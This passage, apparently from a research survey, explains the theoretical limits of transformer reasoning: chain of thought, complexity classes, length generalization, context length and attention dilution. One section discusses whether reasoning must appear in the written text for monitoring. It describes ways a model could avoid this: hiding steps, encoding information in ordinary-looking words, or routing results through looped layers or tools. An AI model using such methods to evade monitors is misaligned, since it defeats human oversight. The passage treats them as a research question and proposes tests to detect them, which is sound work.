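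Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on all three tasks with sizes from 5 to 101, using 500 examples of each size. Accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew when reasoning was off, but was nearly perfect when it was on. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. On tasks that are easy according to the theory, the model used far fewer tokens, and the number often levelled off. This supports the theory, although a model that works through a list item by item would show the same linear growth whether or not the task required it.

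The model also used more words than necessary. When it was prompted to reason in exactly 200 words, it was nearly perfect at size 101 on the matching and path tasks, but 50 or 100 words were too few.

### Can a model learn steps that work on longer inputs?

All the positive results so far concern expressivity. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* which chains of thought a transformer can learn from short examples and continue correctly on longer ones. In their idealized setting, the learner sees every correct partial text of up to n tokens and picks a simple transformer that predicts each next token. That transformer must then predict correctly in longer texts.

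Earlier work connected this kind of learning to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier tokens and compare the counts. In the idealized setting, transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments without written steps, where trained transformers generalized reliably on the regular languages inside C-RASP and failed on those outside it.

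Kraus and colleagues give a C-RASP chain of thought for parity. The model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it stops after the fourth word, "odd", which is the answer. This spares the model from having to find a particular bit in the input, which it would need to do if it wrote the running parity bit by bit.

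They proved that any task with a chain of thought in C-RASP is in TC0, however long the text is. For any task outside TC0, there are infinitely many training lengths for which the idealized learner must fail on longer inputs. This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's result, because their simulation requires the model to find the machine's most recent visit to a place on the tape. Kraus and colleagues identify this kind of lookup and the copying of arbitrary strings as two operations that fail to generalize to longer inputs.

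Even with written steps, basic C-RASP cannot solve every task in TC0. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that if basic C-RASP can solve a task with written steps, then for each n, an automaton with a number of states polynomial in n can solve it on all inputs of up to n symbols. This rules out checking whether a string of a's and b's is a palindrome, a task in TC0, because the automaton would need a separate state for each of the 2^(n/2) possible first halves.

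How much this means for a real model depends on the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the vocabulary is finite. Kraus and colleagues proved that the ceiling disappears if the vocabulary grows with the problem, so that each place on the tape has its own "signpost" token, and the text records changes instead of values. The model can then find a place's current value by counting changes instead of searching for the last entry. If a place changed from 0 to 1, back to 0 and to 1 again, the text contains two changes into 1 and one out of it, so the current value must be 1. A real model has a fixed vocabulary, but its context window is also fixed, and half as many signposts as the window has tokens are enough, which means 50,000 for a window of 100,000 tokens.

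How the model encodes positions also matters. The theorem covers the usual position vectors, and its authors expect the same failure with rotary encodings, which are common in language models. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* proves that C-RASP with written steps can carry out any computation if it uses a more general form of relative position encoding. According to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a language model with those encodings.

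The theorem also establishes failure only for some rule relating test length to training length, and that rule may require inputs vastly longer than the training examples. It therefore does not predict that a model trained on 30 symbols will fail at 60. The positive results do not guarantee success at any particular length either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula can determine in general how long the training examples must be for a model to generalize.

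Kraus and colleagues' experiments go from 30 symbols to 60. Small transformers failed to generalize on parity with an ordinary chain of thought, but succeeded with the counting format. Parity is in TC0, so the ceiling on what transformers can compute can't explain the failure. With signposts, models tracking rearrangements of five things stayed accurate up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved this further. These figures come from the three best training runs for each format, so a typical run may do worse. Using numbers as signposts in the prompt also helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on lists of up to 30 items.

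In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) uses the theorem to argue that a pure transformer cannot learn to interpret sentences with unlimited nesting. English can express any Boolean formula, as in "both true and it is not the case that false", and evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete. The conclusion follows if TC0 and NC1 differ and the idealized learner is a fair model of training.

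Wei also uses the argument to explain why transformers score 40.6% on tests of unfamiliar sentence structures, compared with 70.8% for systems with built-in grammatical rules. But these tests stop at 12 levels of nesting. A transformer can evaluate one level after another, so 12 levels need only a fixed number of layers. The theorem applies only when nesting is unlimited, so it cannot explain the low scores.

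### More computation without readable steps

Tokens that carry no information, such as dots, can also give a model extra computation, but they add no depth. Li and colleagues use the lack of added depth to explain why, in an early experiment, a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered immediately.

Their explanation applies to tasks that need more depth. Some tasks need more room for parallel computation, as in the path-finding method that used n³ extra tokens. Amiri and colleagues cite experiments by Goyal and colleagues and by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless tokens did help. In theory, a transformer given a polynomial number of meaningless tokens, such as dots, is still limited to TC0.

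Amiri and colleagues proved that to compute parity using filler dots, a transformer with hard attention would need a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, whereas a readable chain of thought needs only about one token per input symbol. In their experiments with ordinary attention, dots barely improved performance on parity, even when they far outnumbered the input bits.

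Looped layers, which the model runs several times before it produces a token, add depth without adding written steps. Each repetition passes on the full vectors at every position, which hold far more information than a written token can. In the looped construction for the cups, doubling the list from 1,024 to 2,048 swaps adds one repetition of an eight-layer block, while writing out the cups' order after each swap would add at least 1,024 tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that looped designs might therefore scale better than written reasoning.

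### Does the computation per response rule out whole classes of task?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models cannot do whole classes of task because of the amount of computation they perform for each response. This kind of argument works for a single token. If a forward pass over n tokens takes about n² operations, and every method for a task takes at least n³, no model can answer correctly in one pass for all large inputs.

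But a response can contain many tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues show that a task requiring t(n) operations needs at least about t(n)/n² written tokens. A task that takes n³ operations therefore needs at least about n tokens, or 1,000 for an input of length 1,000. The running time sets a minimum response length, and the model cannot do the task only if the response has to be shorter than that. GPT-5.2's results with and without reasoning fit this.

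It is also hard to find tasks to which the argument applies. For most specific problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, researchers have not proved that a solution needs more than linear time, and dividing a linear bound by n² gives no useful bound. The argument is stronger for problems that probably take exponential time. Unless P = NP, which most experts think is false, no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve the hardest of the standard search problems (the NP-hard ones), but the same limit applies to any ordinary computer program.

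Tools weaken the argument further. Applying SHA-1 500 times takes a line or two of code, which a model can write in a few dozen tokens and a computer can run almost instantly. The 40,000 rounds then happen outside the model, so the number of operations the model itself can perform doesn't determine whether the task is possible. The model still has to write correct code and use the result properly, but that is a much smaller job.

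### When must reasoning appear in the text?

The limit on depth may be useful for monitoring AI systems. If a calculation needs a longer chain of steps than one forward pass allows, some intermediate results have to go through the written text, where a person or another program can read them, or through some other outside channel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of about 11,700 elementary operations in a row for a single pass of Gemma 3 27B. In discussing dots, Amiri and colleagues raise the worry that models could do calculations that nobody can audit, and take their parity result as a sign that some calculations rely heavily on explicit tokens.

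Some tasks that people do step by step can be done in far fewer sequential steps. A person would follow 1,000 swaps one at a time, but repeatedly combining them in pairs gives the same result in ten rounds. Other tasks that take people many steps may have similar shortcuts, and proofs that no shortcut exists usually rest on unproved conjectures. A short decision, such as whether to mislead the reader, may not need written steps at all.

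Even if a task requires writing, most of the steps can stay hidden from the reader. With 25 layers available for the swaps, the construction for the cups can combine 17 rearrangements in one pass, such as the last written order and the next 16 swaps. A model could then get through 1,000 swaps by writing the order after every 16 swaps and once at the end, 63 times in total, if we ignore the layers needed to find its place in the list.

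The inference also requires the text to be the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. Looped layers break this condition, as do designs that feed the final vector back in without turning it into a token. A tool can also break it by storing results hidden from the monitor.

The theorems require the text to carry information, but not to make sense to a reader. A model could in principle use 120 ordinary-looking words to represent the 120 orders of the cups. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes testing whether a model uses its written steps by replacing them with a correct version, a slightly corrupted one or irrelevant text of the same length. If the corrupted version changes the answer, the model relies on the text, though the text may still mean something different to the model than to a reader. Paraphrasing the steps would be a further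 check, since it should destroy a code based on word choice but leave ordinary reasoning intact.

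## How does context length limit reasoning?

Written steps take up space in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can attend to. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token. A model that writes out the cups' order after each of 1,000 swaps produces about 6,000 tokens, which share the window with the list of swaps.

A long text can cause trouble in three ways. It may not fit in the context window. It may fit but contain so many tokens that attention to the relevant one becomes too weak. Or the answer may depend on more information from the early part of the text than later positions can receive. A larger window would solve only the first problem.

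### The window as working memory

After the 500th swap, the model needs only the latest order of the cups and the remaining swaps, but an ordinary chain of thought also keeps the 499 earlier orders. The context window must therefore grow with the number of steps, even if the computation uses little memory at any one time.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the context window only has to be as long as the memory a problem requires. Their transformers have a fixed size and precision and can write text of any length, but they attend only to the last s tokens. If s is at least the length of the input, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. Writing more tokens can't make up for a window that is too short, because a Turing machine with that much memory can store the last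 s tokens and compute each new one from them.

In this construction, each new token pushes the oldest one out of the window, so the model first copies the oldest token to the end of the text, changing it if necessary. This is slow, because one step of the Turing machine can require copying everything in the window. Ignoring constant factors, a computation with a million steps and 1,000 memory cells needs a window of 1,000 tokens, but the model may have to write a billion tokens. A model that keeps all its steps in the window writes about a million tokens and needs a window of the same length.

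Looped layers can shorten the window further. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that if a model repeats its layers L times for each token, the window can be about L times shorter, up to a limit on L. The model keeps separate attention keys and values for each repetition, so part of its memory moves from the text into vectors that a reader can't see.

Another solution is to delete finished work. In *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), the model marks the start of a subproblem, writes its working and then the answer. A simple program deletes the working and keeps the answer. One of the tests was satisfiability, where the model tries "true" and "false" for each variable in turn. The number of branches can double with every variable, but only the current branch matters at any moment. Another test used formulas with "for every" and "there exists".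 With ten variables, deletion had these effects:

| Task | Longest text, everything kept | Longest text, finished work deleted | Accuracy, ordinary chain of thought | Accuracy with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Formulas with "for every" and "there exists" | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens | 73% | 100% |

The context window may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Yang and colleagues also found that models trained faster with deletion, even on problems so small that memory didn't matter, so deletion probably also makes the method easier to learn.

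### Summaries and external notes

Coding assistants such as Claude Code can replace earlier text with a summary. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compared this with other ways of managing the context, for a model with a fixed window and fixed precision:

| How the system handles long texts | Memory for an input of length n |
|---|---|
| The model replaces the text so far with a summary | Constant |
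| The model reads from the front of a queue and adds each new token to the end | Proportional to n |
| The model reads and writes external notes | Unlimited |

With summaries, everything the system remembers has to fit in the window. The window is large enough for the cups, since the summary only has to contain their current order. But it isn't large enough to check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because the first string may contain more information than the window can hold. With a queue, a window of two tokens is enough for any computation with memory proportional to n, since the queue holds everything else. The result for external notes comes from earlier work by Schuurmans, who tested the individual operations on a real language model but did not construct a transformer that performs them.

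Constant memory can still be very large. A window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000,000 possible contents, so the limit affects only inputs that are too long for the window. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also proves that a transformer using summaries can simulate any Turing machine if the transformer's size can grow with the logarithm of the memory needed. Each summary in this proof contains the machine's entire memory, whereas a real summary leaves out details that the model may need later.

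External notes raise a different problem. Cui and colleagues point out that if the system around the model can run Python, the combination can compute anything, no matter which model it uses, so the system's success is little evidence of what the transformer can do.

### Why attention gets thinner

Even if everything fits in the window, more text means more competition for attention. An attention head gives each token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Suppose one relevant token scores δ higher than each of n distractors. Its weight is then

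e^δ / (e^δ + n)

The relevant token's part, e^δ, stays the same as n grows. To see how large δ is in practice, we can use measurements by Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They gave Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The difference between the highest and lowest score in a head was 5.69 on average and 14.78 at most. In the best case, the relevant token has the highest score and every distractor has the lowest:

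| Distractors | Relevant token's weight, average head | Relevant token's weight, head with the widest range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 72% |

Veličković and colleagues proved that every head of this kind must eventually lose focus as the text grows. With a finite vocabulary, a given model's attention scores stay within fixed bounds however long the text is, so the weight on any one token eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the text's length. However, the head with the widest range in the table would need about 260 million distractors before its weight on the relevant token fell below 1%. The theorem therefore allows some heads to stay focused over any context window in use today.

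To keep half the attention weight under softmax, the relevant token must outscore each of n distractors by a gap δ equal to the natural logarithm of n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 distractors and 13.8 for a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that entmax, a replacement for softmax, avoids this requirement because it can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

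Attention spread thinly over many tokens does harm when the distractors add content of their own to the output. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that a head can prevent this by cancelling out the distractors' values before it sums all the values. If the relevant token has a weight of 0.3%, the output is then a very short vector that still points in the right direction, and a normalization step can restore its length.

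### Accuracy on inputs of up to a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured how well a model can find the one document that answers a question when the whole collection is in its context. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or nearly a million tokens. They also tested MSA-4B, a larger model trained on long texts, and a conventional search system that turns each document into a vector separately and compares it with the question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each system's first choice was correct:

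| Documents | BlockSearch | MSA-4B | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (about 45,000 tokens) | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.2% |

The thinning of attention can't explain the whole drop, because conventional search also got much worse, and it doesn't divide attention among documents. The task itself became harder because the full collection had 24 misleading documents for each question, chosen for their similarity to it. The collection of 500 contained the correct documents for all 400 questions and only about 100 others, so most questions had none of their own misleading documents in it.

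Thinning probably explains most of the difference between BlockSearch and conventional search at 10,000 documents. In one of BlockSearch's layers, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the output stayed about the same size. Other documents made up the rest of the output, so normalization could not have recovered the answer. Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents and restricted attention to fewer documents in some layers. These changes raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%, almost the same as conventional search.

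BlockSearch and MSA-4B are small models built for retrieval, so we can't infer from these figures how accurate the largest current models are at a million tokens. The results suggest that deleting finished work could help long before the window is full, because it removes distractors as well as freeing space.

### How much information can cross a cut?

Some questions depend on the whole text and not on one part of it. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, argue that language models fail on such questions because too little information gets from earlier positions to later ones. They call their model of this limit the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, and Tomlinson and colleagues later used a slightly more general version for their bounds on written tokens. A BAPO cuts the input x₁…xₙ after some position k and works out the answer from four things:

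- all the tokens after the cut
- a summary of a bits, computed from the tokens before the cut
- at most b tokens from before the cut, together with their positions
- the position k of the cut

The summary cannot depend on what comes after the cut, just as the mask in a transformer stops earlier positions from attending to later ones, so it has to work for every possible continuation. The choice of the b tokens can depend on the later text, but each earlier token must be evaluated separately. If more than b tokens qualify, the answer has to be right whichever b of them are passed on. Computation on either side of the cut is unlimited. A problem is "BAPO-easy" if constant values of a and b are enough for every input length and cut position, and "BAPO-hard" otherwise.

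Looking up an item is easy. Suppose the input is a list of bits followed by the number 37, and the task is to output the 37th bit. The number is always after the cut. If the 37th bit is before the cut, attention can fetch it. Otherwise, it is already available after the cut, along with the number. So a = 0 and b = 1 are enough, even for a list of a million bits.

Majority, the problem of whether a list has more ones than zeros, is hard. If a list of 200 bits is cut in the middle, the first half can contain from 0 to 100 ones, and the summary has to distinguish all 101 possibilities. For example, if the second half contains 60 ones, then 40 ones in the first half make a tie and 41 make a majority. Distinguishing 101 counts takes 7 bits. For a list of 2,000 bits, it takes 10 bits, and in general the summary has to grow with log n. Fetching a few tokens doesn't help, because two first halves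 can agree on all the fetched tokens and still contain different numbers of ones. Schnabel and colleagues proved that this remains true even if b grows almost as fast as n.

### Tests on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

Schnabel and colleagues tested six models from 2024, two sizes each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which had to answer without writing any steps. The inputs had sizes of about 6, 50, 100 and 200, with 100 examples of each. The main comparison was between three easy and three hard tasks:

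| BAPO-easy | BAPO-hard |
|---|---|
| Look up an item in a list | Decide whether a list has more ones than zeros |
| Decide whether two lists are identical | Decide whether a network has a path between two points |
| Find a number that adds up to zero with a given number | Find two numbers that add up to zero with a given number |

Most models did well on the easy tasks at every size. On the hard tasks, accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at size 200 no model did better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 examples, the margin of error around 50% is about 10 percentage points, so a small advantage over guessing could have gone unnoticed. The majority test was also as difficult as possible. At the largest size, each list had 101 of one digit and 100 of the other, so an approximate count was not enough.

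The same difference appeared in more natural tasks. The models were much better at finding the one negative review of a hotel among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also had trouble following a variable through a series of Python assignments, which is a version of the path problem.

### Why written steps help

Schnabel and colleagues proved that with a chain of thought, a = 2 and b = 3 are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve. The model writes out a Turing machine's entire tape after each step, with the machine's state next to the symbol it is reading. To write the next symbol, the model fetches the symbol at the same place in the previous copy, the symbol before that, and the machine's state. The two-bit summary supplies the symbol the machine is reading. However long the computation, each new token depends on only a few pieces of earlier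 information.

Rewriting the whole tape at every step makes the text extremely long, so a method that needs little information to cross the cut can still need a huge context window. A much shorter method for majority is to go through the list and write a running count, so that each step needs only the last count and the next bit.

The experimental results partly match the theorem. When the models could write up to 250 words before answering, they improved modestly on small inputs but still did badly on larger ones. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did very well on the hard tasks, although they often used thousands of tokens and sometimes more than 10,000.

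### No theorem connects BAPO to transformers

Altabaa and colleagues point out that no formal simulation result relates BAPO to transformers. Threshold circuits can reproduce a forward pass, but nobody has proved that a BAPO with small a and b can, so a transformer may still be able to solve a BAPO-hard problem. The claim that real models can pass on only a small, constant amount of information is a hypothesis, and Schnabel and colleagues say they do not know what would cause such a limit.

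This explanation is also doubtful for majority at the sizes tested, because majority needs no more bits there than a task classed as easy. Tracking five cups is BAPO-easy because a 7-bit summary can identify one of the 120 possible orders, however long the list of swaps is. Majority on a 200-bit input also needs a 7-bit summary. Only majority's requirement grows with length, but at length 200 a model that can pass on enough information for one task can do so for the other.

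Imprecise averaging could produce the same failures. A head that attends equally to all 201 digits can compute the fraction of ones, which is 0.5025 if there are 101 ones and 0.4975 if there are 100. The model then has to detect a difference of 0.005, which shrinks as the list grows. BAPO doesn't include this averaging because it models attention as fetching individual tokens. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that learned majority, so GPT-4o's failure does not come from a limit that all transformers share.

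## Do the theorems predict which tasks trained models fail?

BAPO's prediction about majority was right for GPT-4o and wrong for small transformers trained on the task. A single task says little about whether a theory is any good, so Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories predict for 19 tasks and compared the predictions with three experiments. The tasks were:

- checking whether all (or any) of the bits are 1, majority, and parity
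- looking up one item at a position named in the input, or looking up two or three bits and combining them
- combining two or three bits at hidden positions, which the model has to discover during training
- adding two binary numbers
- keeping track of nested brackets, with one or two types of bracket and with or without a limit on depth
- finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it, one, two or three times in a row
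- deciding whether a network contains a particular link, and whether one point can reach another, with and without regard to the direction of the links

The first experiment trained four-layer transformers from scratch, each on inputs of a single size between 8 and 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. The second trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, with 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. The third tested five pretrained models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a question of size up to 128. A task counted as easy if the best training run or the best pretrained model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size. For most tasks, this accuracy was corrected for guessing.

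### Seven theories and a constant guess

The last three columns count the tasks on which each theory's prediction matched the result. The totals differ because some tasks did not suit every experiment.

| Theory | What a forward pass can do, according to the theory | Tasks it calls easy | Small models, same size (of 19) | Small models, longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
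| Star-free | Follow the order of symbols, but not count in cycles (odd, even, odd) | 8 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Anything in AC0 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Anything in TC0 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Count earlier tokens and compare the counts | 7 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Massively parallel computation | Work like many machines with small memories that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
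| BAPO | Pass a constant amount of information from earlier to later positions | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Learn tasks whose answer depends on few of the bits at once | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always answering "hard" | | 0 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The last row shows the score for predicting failure on every task. For the pretrained models, which failed 15 of the 17 tasks, this beats all seven theories. A theory's score for these models depends almost entirely on how often it predicts failure. C-RASP, the best theory, predicts failure on 12 tasks and is right on 12 of the 17, whereas TC0 predicts failure on only two and is right on four.

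C-RASP does better on the small models, where it beats the constant guess by 16 to 11 on inputs of the same size and by 13 to 10 on longer ones, so it does seem to capture something about what small transformers learn. But the scores would be different for another set of tasks, because Altabaa and colleagues chose tasks partly because the theories disagreed about them, and related tasks count several times (there are four versions of the bracket task).

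TC0 predicts poorly because it is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so its "easy" predictions mean little. Its two "hard" predictions, for the questions about reaching one point from another, were right in all three experiments. But the theorem doesn't explain these failures, because it is about networks that keep growing, and the small transformers already failed on networks of eight points.

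C-RASP also probably gets more credit than it deserves. It cannot express even a single hop from a symbol to whatever followed its last occurrence, because it cannot use the content of one token to select which other token to read. The same study proves that a C-RASP program needs on the order of 50,000 counting operations, ignoring constant factors, to look up one of about a million stored items, while one attention head can do it with vectors of 22 numbers.

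An induction head performs a single hop, and small transformers learned the task at every size. The pretrained models failed it at size 128, which counts as a correct prediction for C-RASP. But researchers have found induction heads in pretrained models of many sizes, so it seems unlikely that these five lack them. More probably, describing the operation in words did not lead the models to use these heads, or to use them at the right place in the text.

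### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is in TC0, but the small transformers failed at it even with eight bits. There are 256 eight-bit strings, and each training run used about 524,000 examples, so with the largest training set every string appeared roughly 2,000 times. Accuracy on those training examples was still between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs.

Weights that compute the parity of eight bits clearly exist at this size. One attention head can average the bits, and the feed-forward part then only has to distinguish nine possible averages and give alternating answers. The models could also have memorized the answers to all 256 inputs, but they didn't. This result agrees with the star-free, AC0 and C-RASP bounds, which all predict that parity is hard, but those bounds only rule out a transformer of the kind they describe that computes parity at every length.

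In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation based on training. They measure a task's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 because every flip changes the answer. Majority has an average sensitivity of about 8 because a flip can change the answer only when the vote is as close as possible. Returning the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

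As Hahn had found, one bit out of n usually shifts the result by only about 1/n. For parity, this tiny shift has to turn a clear "even" into a clear "odd", so something has to magnify it. Very large weights can do that. So can a normalization step, which scales a vector to a standard length and therefore magnifies small differences between vectors that are close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that

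C · M ≥ s / √(n · log n) − H / n

where s is the average sensitivity, M is the average squared magnification from normalization, H is the number of heads, and C depends on the size of the weights and the model. For parity, s = n, so the right side grows without limit as the input gets longer. For majority, s grows like √n and the right side stays small.

Magnification makes the solution fragile because it enlarges the effect of small changes in the weights as well as in the input. Suppose the correct outputs are +1 and −1. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights of a parity model changes its outputs by a mean square of almost 1 or more, provided the model is wide enough for its depth. Setting every output to 0 would give a mean square change of 1. The weights that compute parity therefore occupy a very small region, surrounded by weights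 that give useless answers, and gradient descent has little to guide it there.

They also measured this. As they trained transformers on longer inputs, parity solutions became more fragile and majority solutions did not.

The theorem proves that solutions are fragile, but not that training must fail. It applies only when the input is long enough, so it doesn't strictly cover the failure on eight bits. Altabaa and colleagues only suspect that it comes closest to the real cause. The theory makes predictions for only nine of the 19 tasks, and it wrongly predicts that small models will learn binary addition and the lookups that combine several bits.

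Sensitivity explains why written steps help with parity at all, which the TC0 theorem can't. If a model writes the running result after each bit, no step is sensitive to the whole input, and Hahn and Rofin note that the fragility disappears.

### More feedback during training

Checking whether a network contains a particular link looks much simpler than computing parity. The input lists the links and then names two points, and the model only has to determine whether that pair is on the list. The small transformers failed to learn this task when they received feedback only on the final answer.

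Altabaa and colleagues then changed the training. They put the question before the list, and after every link the model also had to indicate whether that link was the one in question. With both changes, the task became learnable. At least one run passed the 90% mark at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. One type of model, trained on up to 32 links, also worked on lists of 256. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra feedback and how much from putting the question first, which lets the model check each link as it arrives. The architecture stayed the same, so the original failure was one of learning.

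Feedback probably matters for parity too. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow rearrangements of three or five objects, the same kind of task as the five cups. The training sequences had 100 rearrangements, and the model had to give the order of the objects after each one, without reading its own answers back. Most models started from Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers. They became accurate on sequences up to about the training length, but accuracy fell sharply on longer ones.

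Every rearrangement is odd or even, depending on how many swaps it takes, and determining whether the combined result is odd or even is the parity problem. These models therefore learned parity on sequences of about 100 in a single pass, although the four-layer models failed on eight bits. One likely reason is that feedback after every rearrangement includes the answers for sequences of length one, two and three, so the model could learn the easy cases first. But the models were also larger and saw more data, and nobody has tested these differences separately. Feedback alone does not guarantee success, since the small transformers that received partial results for the five-object task without reading them back mostly did no better than guessing.

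### The methods that training found

Li and colleagues also studied how their models solved the task. They took a sequence, changed its first rearrangement so that the final order differed, and ran the model on the changed version. They then replaced the vectors at the first t positions of one layer with those from the original run and checked whether the original answer came back. If a model works through the list one step at a time, information about the first rearrangement moves one position to the right with each layer. If it combines results in pairs, the information moves twice as far in each layer as in the one before.

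The results fit the pairing method, which needs only seven layers for 100 rearrangements if each layer does one round. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula guarantees success on sequences of this length only with 33 layers, so the trained 12-layer models needed fewer layers than the general construction.

Some models used a variant that first works out whether the result is odd or even and then uses pairing for the rest. In their early layers, some attention heads attended mainly to the odd rearrangements, as one would expect if the model were counting them. These models did less well on long sequences, where they could still get odd or even right after they had started getting the exact order wrong. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

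The models learned the same methods for three objects as for five. Constant depth is enough for three, but Li and colleagues found no sign of a constant-depth method. The complexity class did not predict which method these models would learn. The researchers caution that such tests can rule out methods but cannot prove that a model uses exactly the method that fits the results.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a similar method in transformers trained to find paths through networks. The model reads a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path between them. The researchers traced which attention operations affected the answer and what information each one used. In almost all cases, the trained models built up a set of reachable points for every point in the network at once. Each layer merged the sets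 of two points, so a set could double in size with each layer. An untrained model showed no such pattern.

Whether a model learned this depended heavily on its training examples. In randomly generated networks the goal is usually one or two steps away, so a model can do well with simple tricks. A model trained on these networks had low accuracy when it had to look even five steps ahead. When Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer model on examples that gave equal weight to short and long searches and made the tricks useless, it became almost perfect on networks of up to 41 points.

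Reaching that result took 883 million examples, about 1,700 times as many as Altabaa and colleagues showed each of their models. The two tasks differ, and the search models could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Still, the failure on eight-point networks may be due more to the amount and kind of training than to any limit on depth.

The share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the networks grew, even though sets that double at each layer could reach 256 points in eight layers, far more than any of these networks contained. For networks of 31 points, making the model larger did not consistently reduce the number of examples it needed. Models that wrote out their steps could learn each next step of a systematic search with only three layers, but they also struggled with larger networks.

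This points to learnability rather than depth, but we don't know how well wide models handle large networks. The test with growing networks used very narrow models, whose vectors may have had too little room for the larger sets, and the test with wider models kept the networks at one size. All of these models were also tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues allow that much larger ones might learn to search.

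### Large models that fail where small ones succeed

With reasoning switched off, the five pretrained models solved only two of the 17 tasks at size 128: checking whether all the bits are 1, and checking whether a network contains a given link. They failed at checking whether most of the bits are 1 and at looking up an item by its position. The four-layer transformers learned both tasks on inputs twice as long.

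The architecture therefore rules out neither task, but the large models had less help. For the lookup task, the small model had a special token for each position and up to 65,536 examples from which to learn what the tokens meant. GPT-5 got only three examples and a row of letters, with the words "Query position" and a number. It had to work out which letter the number referred to, in a list that started partway through its prompt. A model that can fetch an item from any given location may still fail at this because it can't count to 87 in one pass. The result doesn't show whether such a model never learned to count positions, or learned to but didn't do so here.

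The link question produced the opposite result. The pretrained models solved it when the question came at the end, the arrangement the small transformers could not learn from final answers alone. Pretraining on ordinary text presumably gives a model a lot of practice at checking whether something appeared earlier.

Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning switched on. It solved every task up to size 128 except nested brackets, binary addition and one of the combined lookups. The tasks it solved included parity and both questions about reaching one point from another, which are hard for a single pass according to every theory that applies to them.

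These exceptions do not follow the complexity classes either. Binary addition is in AC0, the lowest of the three classes, yet GPT-5 still failed it. Long answers leave more room for error, even when each part takes only a shallow calculation, and the model had to get all 129 bits of the sum right. Between 3% and 25% of its responses, depending on the format, ran out of tokens before finishing, but excluding them would not have changed the grade. In the bracket task, the model had to list every legal next symbol after each of up to 256 brackets, and Altabaa and colleagues think this answer format probably caused the failures.

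### Three-digit multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and much-cited study, drew more sweeping conclusions from failures of this sort. In its tests, ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell towards zero for longer numbers.

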